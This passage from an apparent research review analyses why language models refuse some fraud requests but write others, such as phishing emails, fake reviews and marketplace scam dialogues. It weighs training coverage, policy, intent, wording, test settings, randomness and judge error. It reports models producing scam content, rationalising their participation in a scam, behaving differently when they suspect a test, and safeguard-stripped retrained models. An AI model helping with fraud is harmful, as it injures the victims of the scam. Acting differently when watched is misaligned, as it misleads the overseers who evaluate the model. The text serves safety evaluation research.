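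Models that write scams can still recognise them. In *GuardPhish*, Gemma 2 (27B), Qwen 2.5 (7B) and Phi-3 (14B) detected phishing intent well when asked to label prompts, but still wrote phishing content at high rates. Like the marketplace sellers that recognised the scam, they may have needed more examples of refusing.

If coverage explains uneven refusal, a model trained on many phishing examples and no fake-review examples should refuse to write phishing emails but agree to write fake reviews. This difference should persist across different wordings of the request, repeated runs and different judges scoring the answers. Adding fake-review refusals to the training data should then narrow the gap more than adding the same number of refusals on other subjects. Without such a test, several other explanations for the gap remain possible.

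### Developer policy

Some models may fulfil a request because their developers decided they should. SORRY-Bench gives good evidence of this for topics other than fraud. GPT-4o fulfilled most requests for advice on adult subjects, which earlier GPT models had mostly refused, but it refused every request for explicit sexual content. Xie and colleagues point out that this matches the rules OpenAI published in May 2024, which allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica.

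The overall share of requests that models fulfilled also changed quickly between versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 27% of requests in its June 2023 version, 11% in November after users complained that it refused too much, and 16% in January 2024. Google's Gemini fell from 33% to 7%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama rose from 12% for Llama 2 to 35% for Llama 3, even though more public safety data was available by then. A lack of public data is therefore unlikely to explain why Llama 3 refused less.

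For fraud, Mai and colleagues found that the choice of model affected how usable the answers were more than anything else they varied. On the scale of their statistical model, the gap between the most and least helpful models was 4.82, compared with 1.92 across kinds of fraud. Models differ in training data and methods as well as policy, so this result fits several explanations.

Mai and colleagues also tested two models that other people had retrained to remove their safeguards. About 22.5% of these models' answers were at least ready to use, compared with 5.6% for all models together. One of the two models wrote a backstory for a fake dating profile while advising the user to "be authentic and honest". It seems to have kept some of what it learned about deception in safety training but no longer acted on it. A model can therefore help with fraud even if its original training included suitable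 examples.

Policy probably can't explain why a model would write a lottery scam letter, since few developers would want that. It could easily explain why a model would write placeholder reviews or translate a sales message. Researchers could separate policy from coverage by comparing a model's answers with its developer's published rules. If the rules ban all scams, but the model refuses lottery letters and writes fake road-toll messages, a gap in training is a more likely explanation than policy. If the rules allow sample reviews, a model that writes them is working as intended.

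### Unclear intent

A model may also help because it can't tell that anything is wrong. The marketplace instructions never used the word "scam", although they told the model, acting as the seller, to discourage the buyer from collecting the item and to get the money in advance. When the model played along and its readable reasoning showed no sign that it had recognised a scam, the buyer paid in 85% of conversations, compared with 48% when the model recognised the scam but still played along.

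Recognition therefore helped, but it often wasn't enough. In one conversation that ended in payment, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement seemed legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture to deliver. DeepSeek treated one conversation as role-play and decided to comply. The study suggests that models should consider what the other person could lose, as well as their own honesty. Training examples could teach this, but adding more scam letters might not.

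In 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, the model wrote that the situation might be staged, sometimes because a payment address ended in "example.com". The models that did so were mostly those that declined to run the scam, so they might behave less safely with a real buyer.

Mai and colleagues came closer to isolating intent by asking for the same information with and without a stated criminal purpose. For identity theft, the average grade was 1.17 when the request stated a criminal purpose and 1.89 when it gave an innocent-sounding one. The gap was smaller for romance scams and executive impersonation. The researchers suggest that the line between legitimate and harmful requests is less clear for such social deception.

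The same method would work for fake reviews. A researcher could ask for a dozen restaurant reviews, then repeat the request with one added sentence saying the owner will post them as real customers' opinions. If the model writes the first set and refuses the second, unclear intent explains the first result. If it writes both, the researcher would need to look at policy or training data for an explanation.

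### Wording and test settings

Models can respond differently to the same harmful request when it is worded differently. In SORRY-Bench, six of eight models fulfilled slightly fewer requests when Xie and colleagues turned the instructions into questions. Adding technical vocabulary raised fulfilment by 8 to 19 percentage points in all eight. These figures cover all 44 of the benchmark's classes, so the effect on fraud could be larger or smaller.

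Wording and coverage partly overlap as explanations. A dataset might contain plenty of scams but phrase nearly all of them as blunt commands, leaving a model unprepared for a polite question. To find out which kind of variety is missing, researchers could keep one scam and change its wording, then keep the wording as similar as possible and change the scam. If refusals vary mainly with the wording, the training data needs more varied phrasing, whereas if they vary mainly with the scam, it needs more kinds of fraud.

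The form of the message can matter too. *GuardPhish* measured how often models' outputs were ready to use as phishing material. For Qwen 2.5 (7B), the rate was 87.5% on requests for phone scripts, while text messages had the lowest rates across the models. The researchers attribute the text-message result to prompts too short and sparse for the models to produce anything convincing. A low rate can therefore reflect a poor attempt at fraud rather than a refusal, so the higher rate for phone scripts is not necessarily evidence of a gap in training on phone scams.

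Test settings can change the results even when the model and its training stay the same. When Xie and colleagues left out the formatting that Llama 2 expects around a user's message, the fulfilment rate of its 7-billion-parameter version rose from 14% to 44%. Adding a general instruction to be safe and helpful cut the rate for Llama 3 8B from 22% to 9%. Two studies that test the same model on fraud could easily disagree because their settings differ, so any comparison meant to reveal a coverage gap needs identical settings.

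### Random variation

The same model can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Mai and colleagues asked a model about software for gathering information on a target without leaving obvious traces. In one run the model refused because it detected signs of malicious intent, and in another it gave technical details.

To measure how common such changes are, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench through four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperature settings. A judge labeled each response as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different labels on different runs. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick its most likely next word, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label. Some of those changes came from the judge, not the model.

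Xie and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeating their test three times on 26 models made little difference. The two findings are compatible because Xie and colleagues looked mainly at fulfilment rates across 440 requests, where changes in opposite directions cancel out, while Larsen tracked individual prompts.

Chance matters much more in a class of ten requests. If a model had a 30% chance of fulfilling each fraud request, a single run would give a fulfilment rate of 10% or less about 15% of the time, and 50% or more another 15%.

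Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the copyright prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers to each prompt had the same label. The figure was 22% for hacking and zero for self-harm. He suggests that models' answers vary most where it is unclear what counts as harm. If he is right, answers to requests for fake reviews would probably be less stable than answers to requests for lottery scam letters.

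Repeated testing can separate the effects of chance from those of coverage. If a model refuses a fake-review request in half of 20 runs, a single response is little evidence about its training. If it writes the reviews all 20 times and refuses to write a phishing email all 20 times, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Inconsistent answers don't rule out thin coverage, because a weakness in training could also cause them.

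### The judge

Most large tests use another model to decide whether an answer is a refusal, and the choice of judge can greatly change the result. Xie and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels. At the error rates they measured, if 30 of 100 answers fulfilled the request, the HarmBench classifier would label about 17 as fulfilling it, GPT-4o about 26 and the WildGuard classifier about 48. A researcher who used a different judge for each topic could find a large gap in refusal rates between fraud and theft where none existed.

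Disclaimers are one reason a judge may misclassify a compliant answer as a refusal. Xie and colleagues describe an answer that contained the misleading tweet a user had asked for, followed by a statement that the model didn't support the message. Their judge counted this as a refusal. An answer with five fake reviews and advice to post only genuine ones could be misclassified in the same way.

Judges may also be less consistent on financial topics. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge requests for automated decisions and for advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge rated 13% of the requests as safe, while another rated 81% as safe. Every judge rated fewer than 10% of the requests about violence, self-harm and crime as safe. The study didn't examine fraud separately.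 An openly criminal lottery letter would probably get consistent ratings, but a bank script might divide the judges as much as financial advice did.

Both fraud studies checked their automated graders against people, and the graders did reasonably well. In the marketplace test, the automated labels for how a conversation ended matched a human coder's in 92% of a sample of 100 conversations. Mai and colleagues measured agreement on how usable the answers were, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.72 between their automated grader and human experts, compared with 0.85 between the experts.

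Judge error is the easiest of these explanations to rule out. Two people could label a few hundred answers to fraud requests in a day or two, without knowing which model wrote each answer or how the automated judge labeled it. If the refusal gap between phishing emails and fake reviews disappears under their labels, there is no need to retrain a model to explain it.
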